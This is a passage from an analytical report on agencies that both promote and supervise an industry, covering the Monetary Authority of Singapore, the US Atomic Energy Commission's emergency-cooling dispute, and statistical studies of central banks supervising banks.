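The separation between departments has become clearer over time. When MAS created its FinTech and Innovation Group in 2015, one office in the group both wrote rules for payment services and promoted new payment services. (Fintech is the use of new technology in financial services.) By 2019, a separate Technology Risk and Payments Department supervised payments.

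That department had a conflict of its own. MAS operates the system through which banks pay each other. The department's head oversaw that system but was also MAS's chief cyber security officer, with a seat on the committee responsible for running the system. The IMF's *Singapore Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2019) recommended that MAS clarify the role to keep the department independent. It also found too few staff supervising payment systems, while MAS was spending heavily to encourage new ones.

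Much of the money for promotion comes from the Financial Sector Development Fund, created by the MAS Act. The fund has its own accounts and audit, so outsiders can see how much MAS spends on growth, as they can see what British banks pay for the PRA. But MAS controls the fund, and the managing director of MAS oversees both the staff who award grants and the staff who supervise the recipients.

#### Ministers on the board

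The President appoints the chairman on the cabinet's recommendation. Other directors serve terms of up to three years. The board must keep the government informed of its regulatory, supervisory and monetary policies and give the minister in charge any information the minister requires about MAS's work. In March 2024 that minister was Lawrence Wong, who was also finance minister and chairman of MAS, so the board had to report to its own chairman. In 2025 the chairman was Gan Kim Yong, a deputy prime minister and the minister for trade and industry.

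The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes how ministers take part in the Authority's decisions in its *Peer Review of Singapore* (2018). A committee called the Chairman's Meeting approves major decisions on financial stability and supervisory policy. Ministers held four of its five seats at the time, and the managing director held the other. The four were the chairman, who was a deputy prime minister, the deputy chairman, who was a trade minister, and two other directors.

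The reviewers found no inappropriate government interference in decisions about financial stability, but they found it unclear who was responsible for what. MAS managers were supposed to carry out policy on their own once the committee had approved it, yet the committee also approved individual measures to restrain the property market. The FSB suggested either explicitly giving the committee the job of approving such measures, with safeguards, or letting managers decide and answer for the results.

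Political involvement in property policy coincided with strict measures. Between 2009 and 2017, MAS and several ministries tightened policy eight times, using taxes, lending limits and the supply of land. But ministers had their own reasons to hold down house prices. It would be a harder test of MAS's independence if supervisors wanted to restrict a business that ministers wanted to attract.

### What the IMF concluded

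The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has examined MAS repeatedly and has generally admired its supervision but doubted its independence. The IMF's *Public Information Notice* (2004) reports that the executive board supported a review of the MAS Act to strengthen the authority's "accountability and independence", and wanted more openness about supervisory actions. In 2007 the government wrote the four objects into the Act but kept a minister as MAS's chair.

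In 2013 the IMF addressed the double role directly. The IMF's *Singapore* (2013) called the country's regulation and supervision "among the best globally". A companion report, the IMF's *Singapore*, gave much of the credit to strong support from the government of the day. This is a compliment with a warning in it, since a later government could withdraw that support. The IMF recommended that Singapore:

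- ensure that the duty to develop the industry did not compromise supervision
- consider changing the structure of the board to make supervision more independent
- make MAS more independent when it deals with failing banks

The 2017 ranking responded to the first recommendation and brought the Act closer to Basel Core Principle 1, which requires a supervisor's other responsibilities to be subordinate to safety. The Workers' Party (2017), the main opposition party, welcomed the change in Parliament and attributed it to the IMF's advice. The government changed the wording of the mandate but not who applied it. It did not act on the other two recommendations, which the IMF's *Singapore* (2019) lists as "Not implemented".

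The 2019 assessment concluded that MAS had so far struck "a good balance" between promoting innovation and keeping finance safe. But the IMF objected that MAS's revised outsourcing guidelines no longer required banks to notify MAS before handing critical functions to outside companies. It warned that without advance notice, supervisors might respond too late. MAS had issued the guidelines in July 2016, and Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Annual Report 2016/2017* lists them among the year's improvements in risk management. The guidelines could therefore count as both stricter supervision and a concession to innovation. MAS dropped the notification requirement before the ranking existed, but had not restored it almost two years after the ranking took effect.

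The Asian Banker's *IMF reaffirms Singapore's financial sector oversight as "among the best globally"* reports that MAS welcomed the assessment and promised to review the recommendations. Ravi Menon, then managing director, said that keeping supervision relevant was "always work-in-progress". MAS did not address the structure of the board in this reply.

The IMF does not appear to have published another full assessment of MAS since 2019. Its *Singapore* (2025) is a regular review of the economy. The most favourable international verdict on MAS's double role therefore predates the failures of 2022.

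### Digital assets

From 2015 MAS tried to make Singapore a fintech centre. It committed about US$170 million in grants, started an annual festival and created a "sandbox" where firms could test new services under relaxed rules while MAS monitored them. In October 2017, two months after the ranking took effect, MAS announced a plan to expand the financial sector by more than 4% a year, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Singapore aims to strengthen financial services sector* (2017).

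Cryptocurrency firms came too, attracted by low taxes, clear laws and officials who welcomed new technology. MAS was more cautious about cryptocurrencies themselves. Menon later summed up its position as yes to digital asset innovation and no to cryptocurrency speculation, but a firm's business could easily involve both.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | MAS advises the public to act with extreme caution towards cryptocurrencies |
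| January 2020 | A new law requires firms that deal in cryptocurrencies in Singapore to have a licence |
| January 2022 | MAS tells firms to stop advertising cryptocurrencies to the general public |
| April 2022 | Parliament passes a law to license Singapore firms that serve only foreign customers |
| May to August 2022 | Several firms with links to Singapore fail or freeze withdrawals |
| November 2023 | MAS settles its restrictions on services to retail customers |
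| June 2025 | The licensing requirement for firms with only foreign customers takes effect |

#### The failures of 2022

In May 2022 TerraUSD, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar, collapsed along with its sister currency, and holders lost about $40 billion. The company behind it, Terraform Labs, was incorporated in Singapore. The losses helped ruin Three Arrows Capital, an investment fund that had been run from Singapore. Hodlnaut, a Singapore company that paid interest on cryptocurrency deposits, froze withdrawals in August.

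MAS replied that these "Singapore-based" firms had little to do with its regulation of cryptocurrencies. It had never licensed Terraform Labs. Three Arrows had only a light registration as a fund manager, which capped the assets it could manage at S$250 million. MAS could also point to its strictness over licences, as more than 100 of about 170 applicants had withdrawn or been rejected by the end of 2021.

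This defence is accurate but incomplete. MAS had given Hodlnaut approval in principle in March 2022, and cancelled it only after the company froze withdrawals. Other firms could operate under an exemption while MAS considered their applications. MAS had been investigating Three Arrows since June 2021 for exceeding the cap and giving false information. It did not publicly reprimand the firm until 30 June 2022, three days after a court in the British Virgin Islands ordered its liquidation. In 2023 MAS banned the two founders from Singapore's financial industry for nine years.

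In 2019 the IMF had also warned MAS that a failure anywhere in a global network of crypto companies could harm MAS's reputation, even if MAS regulated only the Singapore entity and mainly to prevent money laundering. The IMF described MAS's legal power to extend its rules to new kinds of token as "exceptionally wide", but agreed that the small risk to financial stability did not yet require using it. The eventual failures did little damage to Singapore's banks, so MAS and the IMF were right about stability, but some customers lost their savings.

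#### Restrictions on retail trading and licences

After the failures, MAS required firms to hold customers' assets in trust and barred them from lending out retail customers' tokens. It also prohibited bonuses for trading, loans to buy cryptocurrency and payment by Singapore credit cards, and required firms to check that retail customers understood the risks. MAS did not ban retail trading, partly because customers could easily turn to websites abroad.

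The longest delay was in regulating companies that had an address in Singapore but served only foreigners. In June 2019 the IMF encouraged Singapore to apply its money laundering rules to all digital token companies created there. Parliament passed a law to do this in April 2022, shortly before TerraUSD collapsed, so MAS was not merely reacting to that scandal. The requirement took effect on 30 June 2025, six years after the IMF's advice. MAS then announced that it would generally refuse licences to such companies because it could not supervise business done elsewhere, and companies without a licence had to stop.

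No public document shows a supervisor at MAS asking for faster action and a development official refusing. New technology, changing international standards and a long legislative process could all explain the delay. The public record does show that promotion came first and most of the protection for customers came after the losses. MAS also continued to promote the parts of the industry it approved of. In September 2022 Wong, then finance minister and deputy chairman of MAS, launched a new plan for the sector, which MAS described as "growth strategies". Fintech News Singapore reports later initiatives on digital assets, as well as S$100 million in grants for quantum computing and artificial intelligence in finance.

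### The 1MDB closures

The best evidence that MAS can put supervision first is its treatment of banks that handled money from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. American prosecutors say officials and their associates stole about $4.5 billion from the fund. Some of the money passed through private banks in Singapore.

On 24 May 2016 MAS ordered BSI Bank, the local subsidiary of a Swiss private bank, to close, the first time since 1984 that it had withdrawn a merchant bank's approval. MAS fined BSI S$13.3 million for 41 breaches of money laundering rules and referred six senior managers and employees to prosecutors. In October it closed the Singapore branch of Falcon, another Swiss private bank. By May 2017 it had fined eight banks a total of S$29.1 million.

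MAS publicised the misconduct and named the banks, even though Singapore wanted to attract private banking for wealthy foreigners. An authority that cared only about growth might have just warned the banks privately.

The closures did less harm to Singapore than they might seem to have done. EFG, a third Swiss bank, had already agreed to buy BSI's parent, and MAS let it take over the Singapore business, so most clients could stay. By the time of the closures, newspapers had covered the scandal for a year, and American and Swiss authorities were investigating. MAS had found lapses at BSI in 2011 and more serious ones in 2014, and an inspection in 2015 revealed how widespread they were. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, whose biggest shareholder is a state investment company, was fined S$1 million and kept its licence. MAS said that DBS's weaknesses were not pervasive. That may well be right,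 but MAS has yet to show that it would act as severely against a bank whose closure would hurt Singapore's economy.

A later case was more closely connected to MAS's promotional work. MAS approves tax incentives for family offices, which each manage one rich family's wealth, and the number of these offices grew from about 400 in 2020 to 1,400 in 2023. In August 2023 police arrested ten foreigners in a money laundering case and eventually seized assets worth about S$3 billion. Some of the accused had links to family offices that held the incentives. In July 2025 MAS fined nine financial institutions S$27.45 million for failures connected with the case. International assessors had told Singapore in 2016 to improve its understanding of how criminals could exploit its private banks.

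### When reputation aligns the two aims

Singapore's officials explain the double role by arguing that strict supervision is good for business. Clients choose a financial centre partly because they trust it, so a scandal that ruins its reputation also drives clients away. A ministerial speech that Mondo Visione (2024) published presents wider powers for MAS to investigate misconduct as part of keeping Singapore a "safe and trusted" financial centre. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Central Bank Pledges Vigilance on Inflation, Scams and Climate Finance* quotes a similar commitment to protect the country's reputation through "robust supervision".

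The 1MDB closures fit this argument well, as does the government's response to the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, lost $275 million on FTX, and Wong told Parliament that the investment had damaged Temasek's reputation as well as its finances. Officials who worry about reputation have a reason to supervise strictly even when their main interest is growth.

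But an authority concerned with its reputation counts only the harm that its customers and critics will hold against it. Suppose that admitting a lightly supervised crypto firm would bring Singapore S$10 million a year in wages and taxes, and that the firm has a 2% chance of failing each year. A failure would cost the firm's customers, nearly all of them abroad, S$1 billion. It would also cost Singapore S$200 million in business lost because of the damage to its reputation.

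| Yearly effect | S$ million |
|---|---|
| Benefit to Singapore | 10 |
| Expected cost to Singapore's reputation (2% of 200) | 4 |
| Expected loss to customers (2% of 1,000) | 20 |

An authority that protects only Singapore's reputation would admit the firm, because the benefit of 10 exceeds the reputational harm of 4. If it also counted the customers' losses, the total harm would be 24 and it would refuse. These figures are invented, but there is a real gap between the two measures of harm whenever victims live elsewhere or blame the company rather than the country that hosted it.

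The aims also diverge when the losses from lax supervision may fall to a later government, as in the United States. Some clients prefer a centre where they face few questions, and will leave if it becomes stricter. Concern for reputation can also discourage enforcement, since an authority that wants its financial centre to look clean may prefer to correct a bank in private. Publicising penalties, which the IMF's board asked for in 2004, makes it harder to keep such corrections private.

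Ordinary banking offers a documented example of safety competing with costs. In 2017 Singapore gave MAS the power to "bail in" a failing bank, making its creditors absorb losses so that taxpayers do not have to. The power covered only creditors who had agreed to rank behind others, not holders of the bank's senior debt. Every other FSB member with such a law included senior debt. The FSB warned that the limit left less money to absorb losses in a country whose three largest local banking groups had assets worth three times its yearly output.

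MAS replied that a wider power could spread panic and raise banks' borrowing costs, which would affect the efficiency of the economy. It added that it required more capital from its largest banks than international standards did. The arguments about panic and capital concern safety. The argument about borrowing costs concerns competitiveness, though the FSB answered that higher costs were part of the purpose, because cheap borrowing had reflected an expectation that governments would rescue banks. The IMF repeated the advice in 2019. Nothing published shows how much weight MAS gave to each reason, so an outsider cannot tell whether it put soundness ahead of growth, as the Act requires, or saw no conflict between them.

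## The US Atomic Energy Commission: promotion and safety in one agency

The Monetary Authority of Singapore still both supervises and develops Singapore's financial industry. The United States gave one agency a similar combination of jobs in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to help civilian nuclear power grow and also decide whether each private reactor was safe enough to build and run. The AEC separated the two jobs internally in 1961, and Congress ended this arrangement in 1974 by abolishing the agency.

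Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes in detail how the arrangement worked up to 1971. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work, sponsored the book but left the conclusions to Walker.

### Two duties in one law

Congress created the AEC in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The President appointed its five commissioners, who decided by majority vote, and a general manager ran the staff. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 added the duties of encouraging companies to use nuclear energy and protecting the public from its radiation.

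To encourage companies, the AEC offered to research power reactors in its own laboratories, subsidise companies' research and, for seven years, waive its usual charges for lending them fuel. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC's safety rules were meant to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology before it was born.

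Congress oversaw the AEC through a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which by the early 1960s authorised its whole budget. The committee wanted safe reactors, but it also wanted more of them, and it often complained that licensing held the industry back.

The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of electricity companies wanted to build the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a "breeder" that would produce more fuel than it used. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, had grave reservations because there was little experimental evidence about the design. The AEC approved construction anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the advisory committee to review every application and publish its advice. In 1966 some of Fermi's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though the accident did not seriously threaten the public.

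### The separation of 1961

In *Regulation and Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (1960), a letter to the AEC's chairman, the advisory committee called for separation "at the highest level practicable". It acknowledged that creating two agencies could achieve this, but for the time being it preferred two groups inside the AEC, with one commissioner specialising in safety. It also wanted the safety staff to have some influence over safety research.

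Three proposals were under discussion by the spring of 1961. William Berman and Lee Hydeman, legal researchers at the University of Michigan, favoured a separate agency. The AEC planned to appoint a Director of Regulation who would report directly to the commissioners. The Joint Committee's staff proposed a licensing board with technical and legal members.

The advisory committee thought that any of the three options could work with sufficiently capable people. It argued against a separate agency in *Joint Committee's Staff Study on Improving the AEC Regulatory Process* (1961) because the AEC and its contractors had most of the knowledge about reactors, and regulators could use it best from inside the AEC. The AEC and the Joint Committee also worried that there were too few nuclear engineers to staff two agencies and that the agencies would quarrel.

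The AEC carried out its own plan in 1961 and added licensing boards in 1962. Harold Price, a lawyer, became Director of Regulation, and his staff no longer answered to the general manager, who ran the promotional work. In 1963 they moved to a different site. Each licensing board had a hearing examiner and two technical experts, drawn from a panel of mostly outsiders. Once the AEC announced a hearing, staff who had worked on the case could not discuss it privately with the board or the commissioners.

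| Feature | Arrangement at the AEC after 1961 |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Growth of the industry and public safety; safety was a condition of each licence |
| Final decision-maker | The five commissioners, for both functions |
| Staff and reporting lines | Director of Regulation for safety, general manager for promotion |
| Information | Limits on private contact during licensing cases |
| Budget | One agency budget; the promotional side managed safety research |
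| Settlement of disputes | The commissioners |
| Outside accountability | The Joint Committee and the courts |

The Director of Regulation could only give advice about the AEC's own reactors. The advisory committee had pointed out in 1961 that people living near a government reactor deserved the same protection as those living near a private one.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so water must keep flowing over it. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency system must cover the fuel with water again before it melts. Until the mid-1960s, engineers expected the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactive material even if this system failed. But electricity companies ordered much larger reactors, and in 1966 the advisory committee concluded that molten fuel might break through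 the containment. Safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested under the conditions of a major accident.

The committee drafted a letter calling for vigorous research and better designs. In September 1966 the commissioners asked it not to send the letter, because they feared the public would misunderstand it. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, also thought the letter could harm the industry. He proposed a task force instead, and the committee agreed. Apart from its chairman, the task force had six members from industry and five from AEC-funded research institutions. Its 1967 report acknowledged that containment might fail after a meltdown. The AEC published the report, but its press release did not mention that finding.

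#### Who controlled the research

Contractors did the safety research at AEC sites, mainly in Idaho and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Milton Shaw controlled their funding as head of the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, which was on the agency's promotional side. One of his main tasks was to develop the breeder reactor, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted quickly.

When the White House held down the AEC's budget, Shaw moved money from ordinary reactor safety to breeder safety. Spending on ordinary reactor safety fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Walker believes that even strong protests from the regulators would have made no difference, because only the commissioners could have overruled Shaw, and they shared his priorities.

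The most important experiment was LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho in which engineers would deliberately let the cooling water escape. In 1967 the contractor planned to begin tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 Shaw's division expected them in late 1974. The budget contributed to the delay, but so did poor management by the contractor, a redesign and Shaw's strict quality standards. Meanwhile, the regulators were licensing large reactors without the test results.

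#### What the researchers found

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The test model had only one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the results surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the calculations that designers used.

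Researchers at Oak Ridge studied the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. They found that it could swell much more than industry tests had suggested and obstruct the flow of cooling water. It could also become brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers claimed. If the cladding shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that the water could not cool.

Price had the Idaho results by March 1971. He told the advisory committee that they raised doubts about whether his staff could vouch for several reactors awaiting permits or licences, and he asked a group under Stephen Hanauer, his technical adviser, to investigate. Hanauer then learned from Shaw's division that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would soon lose their jobs unless more money arrived. The researchers had also taken apart the test model to build a better one, and had no money to reassemble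 it. Hanauer asked where else there was trouble they didn't know about.

The regulators therefore received the results within a few months, as supporters of a single agency had hoped. But the regulators could not order further tests or protect the jobs of the people who did the testing.

#### What reached the public

The AEC tried to keep the results inside the agency and at first did not even tell the Joint Committee. Two of its members heard about them on a visit to Idaho, which prompted Seaborg to write to the committee's chairman. The Washington Post reported the story on 26 May 1971.

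On 19 June the AEC issued interim safety criteria, before Hanauer's group had finished its work. The criteria required designers to show that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F in an accident and to assume that emergency water would miss the core while the original coolant was still escaping. A few plants would have to reduce their power by up to about 8%.

The regulatory staff thought the criteria were cautious enough for the time being. But according to Walker, the commissioners hurried mainly for political reasons. They wanted to avoid delays in licensing, reassure the licensing boards, have answers ready for the Joint Committee and protect President Nixon's plan to build a breeder reactor.

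The dispute continued despite the criteria. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called for a halt to new operating licences, while Oak Ridge researchers privately told the AEC that the 2,300°F limit might not always prevent the cladding from becoming brittle. In December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point II, north of New York City, announced that it lacked the information about emergency cooling it needed to grant a licence. The board, which was part of the AEC's internal separation, acted independently of the commissioners in this case.

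The AEC then held a single public hearing on the criteria for all reactors, with about six months of sessions between January 1972 and July 1973. Opponents of nuclear power could question the AEC's witnesses, and researchers from its laboratories repeated in public the doubts they had expressed in private. In December 1973, the AEC adopted final criteria that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and restricted how much of the cladding could oxidise.

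| Cladding temperature | Significance |
|---|---|
| 2,700°F (1,480°C) | Limit that manufacturers considered safe |
| 2,500°F (1,370°C) | Significant embrittlement after 2 minutes in Oak Ridge tests |
| 2,300°F (1,260°C) | AEC's interim limit, June 1971 |
| 2,200°F (1,200°C) | AEC's final limit, December 1973 |
| 1,950°F (1,070°C) | Significant embrittlement after 35 minutes in Oak Ridge tests |

The time at high temperature mattered as much as the peak, so a temperature limit alone could not settle the question. LOFT did not test emergency cooling with a nuclear core until December 1978, when the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The reactors had probably been safer than the critics feared, but the AEC could not have known that when it licensed them.

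### Why Congress divided the agency

The AEC had long accepted that it might have to split. Seaborg and Price remarked in 1970 that the agency had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate "in five or ten years". In 1968 its general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, had listed "maximum objectivity and impartiality" among the advantages of separation, but he thought the disadvantages were greater. These included duplicated administration and obstacles to informal consultation between regulators and developers.

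In 1969 the AEC instead created a panel to hear appeals against licensing decisions, so that the commissioners would handle fewer cases, but they kept the right to review important policy questions. Price complained in 1971 that the public still saw the regulatory staff, the advisory committee and the licensing boards as part of the effort to promote nuclear power.

In July 1971 a federal court also ruled that the AEC had failed to apply a new environmental law properly. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg that summer, thought the regulatory programme needed new leadership and removed Price. In 1973 the next chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. Moving the research removed the most obvious conflict over research money without dividing the agency, but the cooling dispute had already damaged public trust.

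The AEC itself asked for a legal separation in 1973. According to the NRC's account of its origins, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to divide the AEC's duties. Supporters wanted this because a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power would be more credible when it declared a reactor safe.

Energy shortages gave Congress another reason to act. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* combined scattered government energy research in a new Energy Research and Development Administration and gave nuclear safety to the NRC. Its official title gives the purpose as "more efficient management" and doesn't mention a conflict of interest. President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

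### The case for the internal arrangement

The AEC's regulators showed some independence. They resisted plans, favoured by electricity companies and some commissioners, to build reactors in large cities. They also made manufacturers improve emergency cooling and tightened the standards for the steel vessels that hold the fuel, despite complaints from the industry. Walker found that the promotional divisions did not interfere directly in licensing cases, though their views inevitably influenced the regulators' thinking.

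The AEC's own laboratories also discovered the weaknesses in emergency cooling. Manufacturers considered their designs safe enough and were reluctant to pay for more research, so a small separate agency that depended on them for information might have learned less.

Part of the pressure on safety came from outside the AEC. Between 1965 and 1970 the agency's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, but its regulatory staff grew by only about 50%, partly because of government limits on hiring. A separate regulator would have faced the same White House budget office.

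The objection about research still stands, however. The 1961 rules protected individual licensing cases from private lobbying, but let the promotional side decide which safety questions researchers would study, and when. A separate agency could have openly asked Congress for money for its own tests. Inside the AEC, the same five people decided how fast to build reactors, how much to spend on checking them and what to tell the public. Walker blames the AEC's loss of credibility on its habit of putting the industry's development ahead of answering safety questions promptly.

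### What the split changed

The NRC's commissioners had no duty to promote nuclear power. Their own research office, which published *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010), let them commission safety studies without competing with a breeder programme for the same division's money. But they still relied on the new energy agency's laboratories, because the experts and test reactors were there.

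The split left other problems in place. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its methods, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Promotion and safety also remained combined in the energy agency and later the Department of Energy, which continued to oversee the safety of most of their own reactors and weapons plants.

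The NRC also remained exposed to pressure from politicians who wanted the industry to grow. In 2024 Congress ordered it to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The AEC had followed a similar aim in the 1950s.

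## Statistical studies of combined and separate supervision

Economists have compared many supervisors, countries and years, because a single episode, such as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank or the dispute over emergency cooling, cannot show how an arrangement usually works. Most of their studies test whether central banks that supervise commercial banks get worse results than those that do not. One study examines more directly whether monetary policy changes what supervisors do.

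### Interest rates and the Federal Reserve's supervisors

The United States allows a comparison because three federal agencies supervise banks, but only the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are its members, and the FDIC supervises other state-chartered banks. If monetary policy influences supervision, we would expect the Federal Reserve's treatment of troubled banks to change with interest rates, but not that of the other two agencies.

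In *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?*, Ioannidou (2003) tested this with 1,013 formal actions from 1990 to 1998. These were legally binding orders and agreements that required banks in serious financial trouble to repair their finances. Supervisors have some discretion over such actions, unlike those the law triggers automatically when a bank's capital falls too low. Ioannidou dated each action to the examination that led to it, because a bank that expects an order starts to improve before it takes effect.

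The statistical model, a probit, converts a weighted sum of factors into the probability that a bank's supervisor will act. The factors included the bank's capital, bad loans, earnings and size, and the state of the economy. Ioannidou added the Federal Reserve's interest rate and estimated a separate weight on it for each supervisor.

| Supervisor | Sets interest rates | Weight on the interest rate |
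|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Yes | −0.0728 |
| OCC | No | −0.0048 |
| FDIC | No | −0.0040 |

A negative weight means that a supervisor acts less often when rates are higher. Only the Federal Reserve's weight was statistically distinguishable from zero. The Federal Reserve became about 22% less likely to act against a troubled bank when its interest rate rose by one percentage point from the average of 5.56%.

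This resembles the forbearance in the invented case of the bank with €100 billion of old loans. Ioannidou suggests that the Federal Reserve was compensating banks for the pressure of higher rates, perhaps to protect its reputation or to prevent one failure from causing others. The data contradict a possibility that Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker raised in 1992, that a central bank might supervise more strictly when it raises rates, to reinforce its monetary policy.

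Ioannidou also checked for other explanations. Economic growth and unemployment affected all three agencies' decisions in much the same way, so the Federal Reserve was not just more sensitive to the economy. The banks it supervised did not appear to be unusually exposed to interest rates either. The result held for all but one of the alternative measures of monetary policy. The journal version, Ioannidou (2005), reports the same main finding.

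The study's main weakness is that the agencies took 86% of the actions between 1990 and 1993, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate from about 8% to 3%. The result therefore depends heavily on one long fall in interest rates. If the Federal Reserve became stricter in those years for an unrelated reason, such as a change in its supervisory policy, this could appear in the model as an effect of monetary policy. The study also leaves out informal warnings, which supervisors may have used in place of formal orders.

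Even if the finding is right, it comes from an institution with almost no internal separation, since the same governors vote on supervision and interest rates. It is good evidence that monetary policy can influence supervision in such an institution, but it does not show whether separate decision-makers would have prevented this.

### What supervisors' ratings add to monetary policy

Influence in the other direction, from supervision to monetary policy, may be helpful. Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, measured how much secret supervisory ratings could improve the Federal Reserve's forecasts. Examiners rated each bank from 1 to 5, giving a 5 to banks they thought had a high probability of failure. Peek and colleagues calculated the share of all bank assets held by banks rated 5 and compared it with the errors in forecasts by the Federal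 Reserve's staff and three private forecasters.

When the share was one percentage point higher, unemployment four quarters later was more than a quarter of a point above the forecasts, and inflation was 1.33 points below them. Published figures on banks' health did not explain these errors, so the useful information came from the secret part of the ratings. The Federal Reserve's staff made the same errors as the private forecasters because most of the staff had no access to the ratings.

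Members of the interest-rate committee did have access, and their votes reflected it. As the share of assets in the weakest banks rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, the probability that a member would vote for tighter policy fell from nearly 40% to under 10%, and the probability of a vote for looser policy rose from under 5% to 23%.

Peek and colleagues regard this as a good use of information, because the votes moved in the direction that would correct for the forecast errors. But they did not test whether the votes moved by the right amount. Some members may have wanted to spare the banks as well as correct the forecasts.

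The study also provides rare evidence about an internal barrier. The Federal Reserve gave ratings only to people who needed them for their work, which excluded most of its forecasters but not the governors and Reserve Bank presidents who voted on monetary policy. The barrier made the forecasts less accurate but did not separate monetary policy decisions from supervision.

The ratings may be less valuable than these results suggest. A 2003 study by Feldman and colleagues, which Ioannidou summarises, tested whether the ratings improved forecasts for periods not used to build the model. Inflation forecasts did not improve, while unemployment forecasts improved by at most 0.17 percentage points. The resulting interest rate was only 0.04 to 0.12 points closer to the ideal one.

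A central bank could ask a separate supervisor for its ratings, but Peek and colleagues argue that ratings need interpretation. Among the 50 largest banks, a rating of 4 also helped predict errors in inflation forecasts and influenced rate-setters' votes. This would make sense if examiners were reluctant to give large banks a 5 and rate-setters knew it. Peek and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. All three had posts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston at a time when bills in Congress would have taken supervision away from the Federal Reserve. The Boston bank also helped Ioannidou build the dataset behind a less flattering result.

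Ampudia and colleagues describe a similar exercise by Beyer and Homar, who used ECB supervisory data. A standard formula, which predicts interest rates from expected inflation and spare capacity in the economy, explained 67% of the variation in changes to the euro area's short-term rate from 2000 to 2016. When they added the share of large banks' assets held by weak banks, the formula explained 80%. The expanded formula tracked the effects of the ECB's seven rate cuts between late 2011 and autumn 2014 especially well.

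The ECB began supervising banks only in November 2014. Its interest rates therefore followed the condition of weak banks, or the economic trouble that came with it, before it had any supervisory duty. An indicator built from market prices raised the explained share to 77%, so much of the relevant information was available without confidential files.

### Inflation

If central banks that supervise banks keep interest rates low to protect them, their countries should have higher inflation. The earliest comparisons, in 1991 and 1992, found higher inflation in countries where the central bank supervised banks. Robert Heller, who made the first comparison, warned that independence might explain the difference, since independent central banks might be both better at controlling inflation and less likely to supervise. Di Noia and Di Giorgio still found the difference in 1999 after allowing for independence.

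Copelovitch and Singer (2008) found that inflation was lower with a separate supervisor, but only in countries with floating exchange rates and medium or large banking sectors. This fits the theory, since a country with a fixed exchange rate cannot freely choose its interest rate, and a central bank has less to protect when the banking sector is small.

Lima, Lazopoulos and Gabriel (2016), in *The Effect of Financial Regulation Mandate on Inflation Bias*, criticised Copelovitch and Singer for averaging their data over five-year periods, which left at most 115 observations, and for not allowing for lasting differences between countries. When they used annual data and took account of whether each central bank had an inflation target, the effect of separation was no longer statistically significant. Gabriel, Lazopoulos and Lima reached the same conclusion in *Central banks as bank supervisors*,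 using a longer dataset and a more flexible method.

| Study | Industrial countries | Years | Inflation where the central bank supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Noia and Di Giorgio | 25 | 1960–1996 | Higher |
| Copelovitch and Singer | 23 | 1975–1999 | Higher in some circumstances |
| Lima and colleagues | 25 | 1975–2012 | No significant difference |
| Gabriel and colleagues | 25 | 1960–2018 | No significant difference |

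The later studies are more convincing because they account for two trends that overlapped. Average inflation in these countries fell from 13.5% in 1975 to 2.2% in 2012, while separate supervision spread from about a third of the countries in 1960 to 14 of the 25 between 2003 and 2009. In a simple comparison, separation could appear to have caused a fall in inflation that had other causes, such as inflation targets.

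However, the absence of a significant effect does not prove that separation has no effect. Seventeen of the 25 countries never changed their arrangement between 1960 and 2018, so there were few changes to study. The early years are also weak evidence about the effects of combining supervision with an independent monetary policy. *The Evolution of Financial Supervision*, by Masciandaro and Quintyn, dates modern supervision to the 1970s. Before then, many governments controlled their central banks and used them to direct lending, and what supervision existed amounted to routine compliance checks.

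### Bank failures and financial crises

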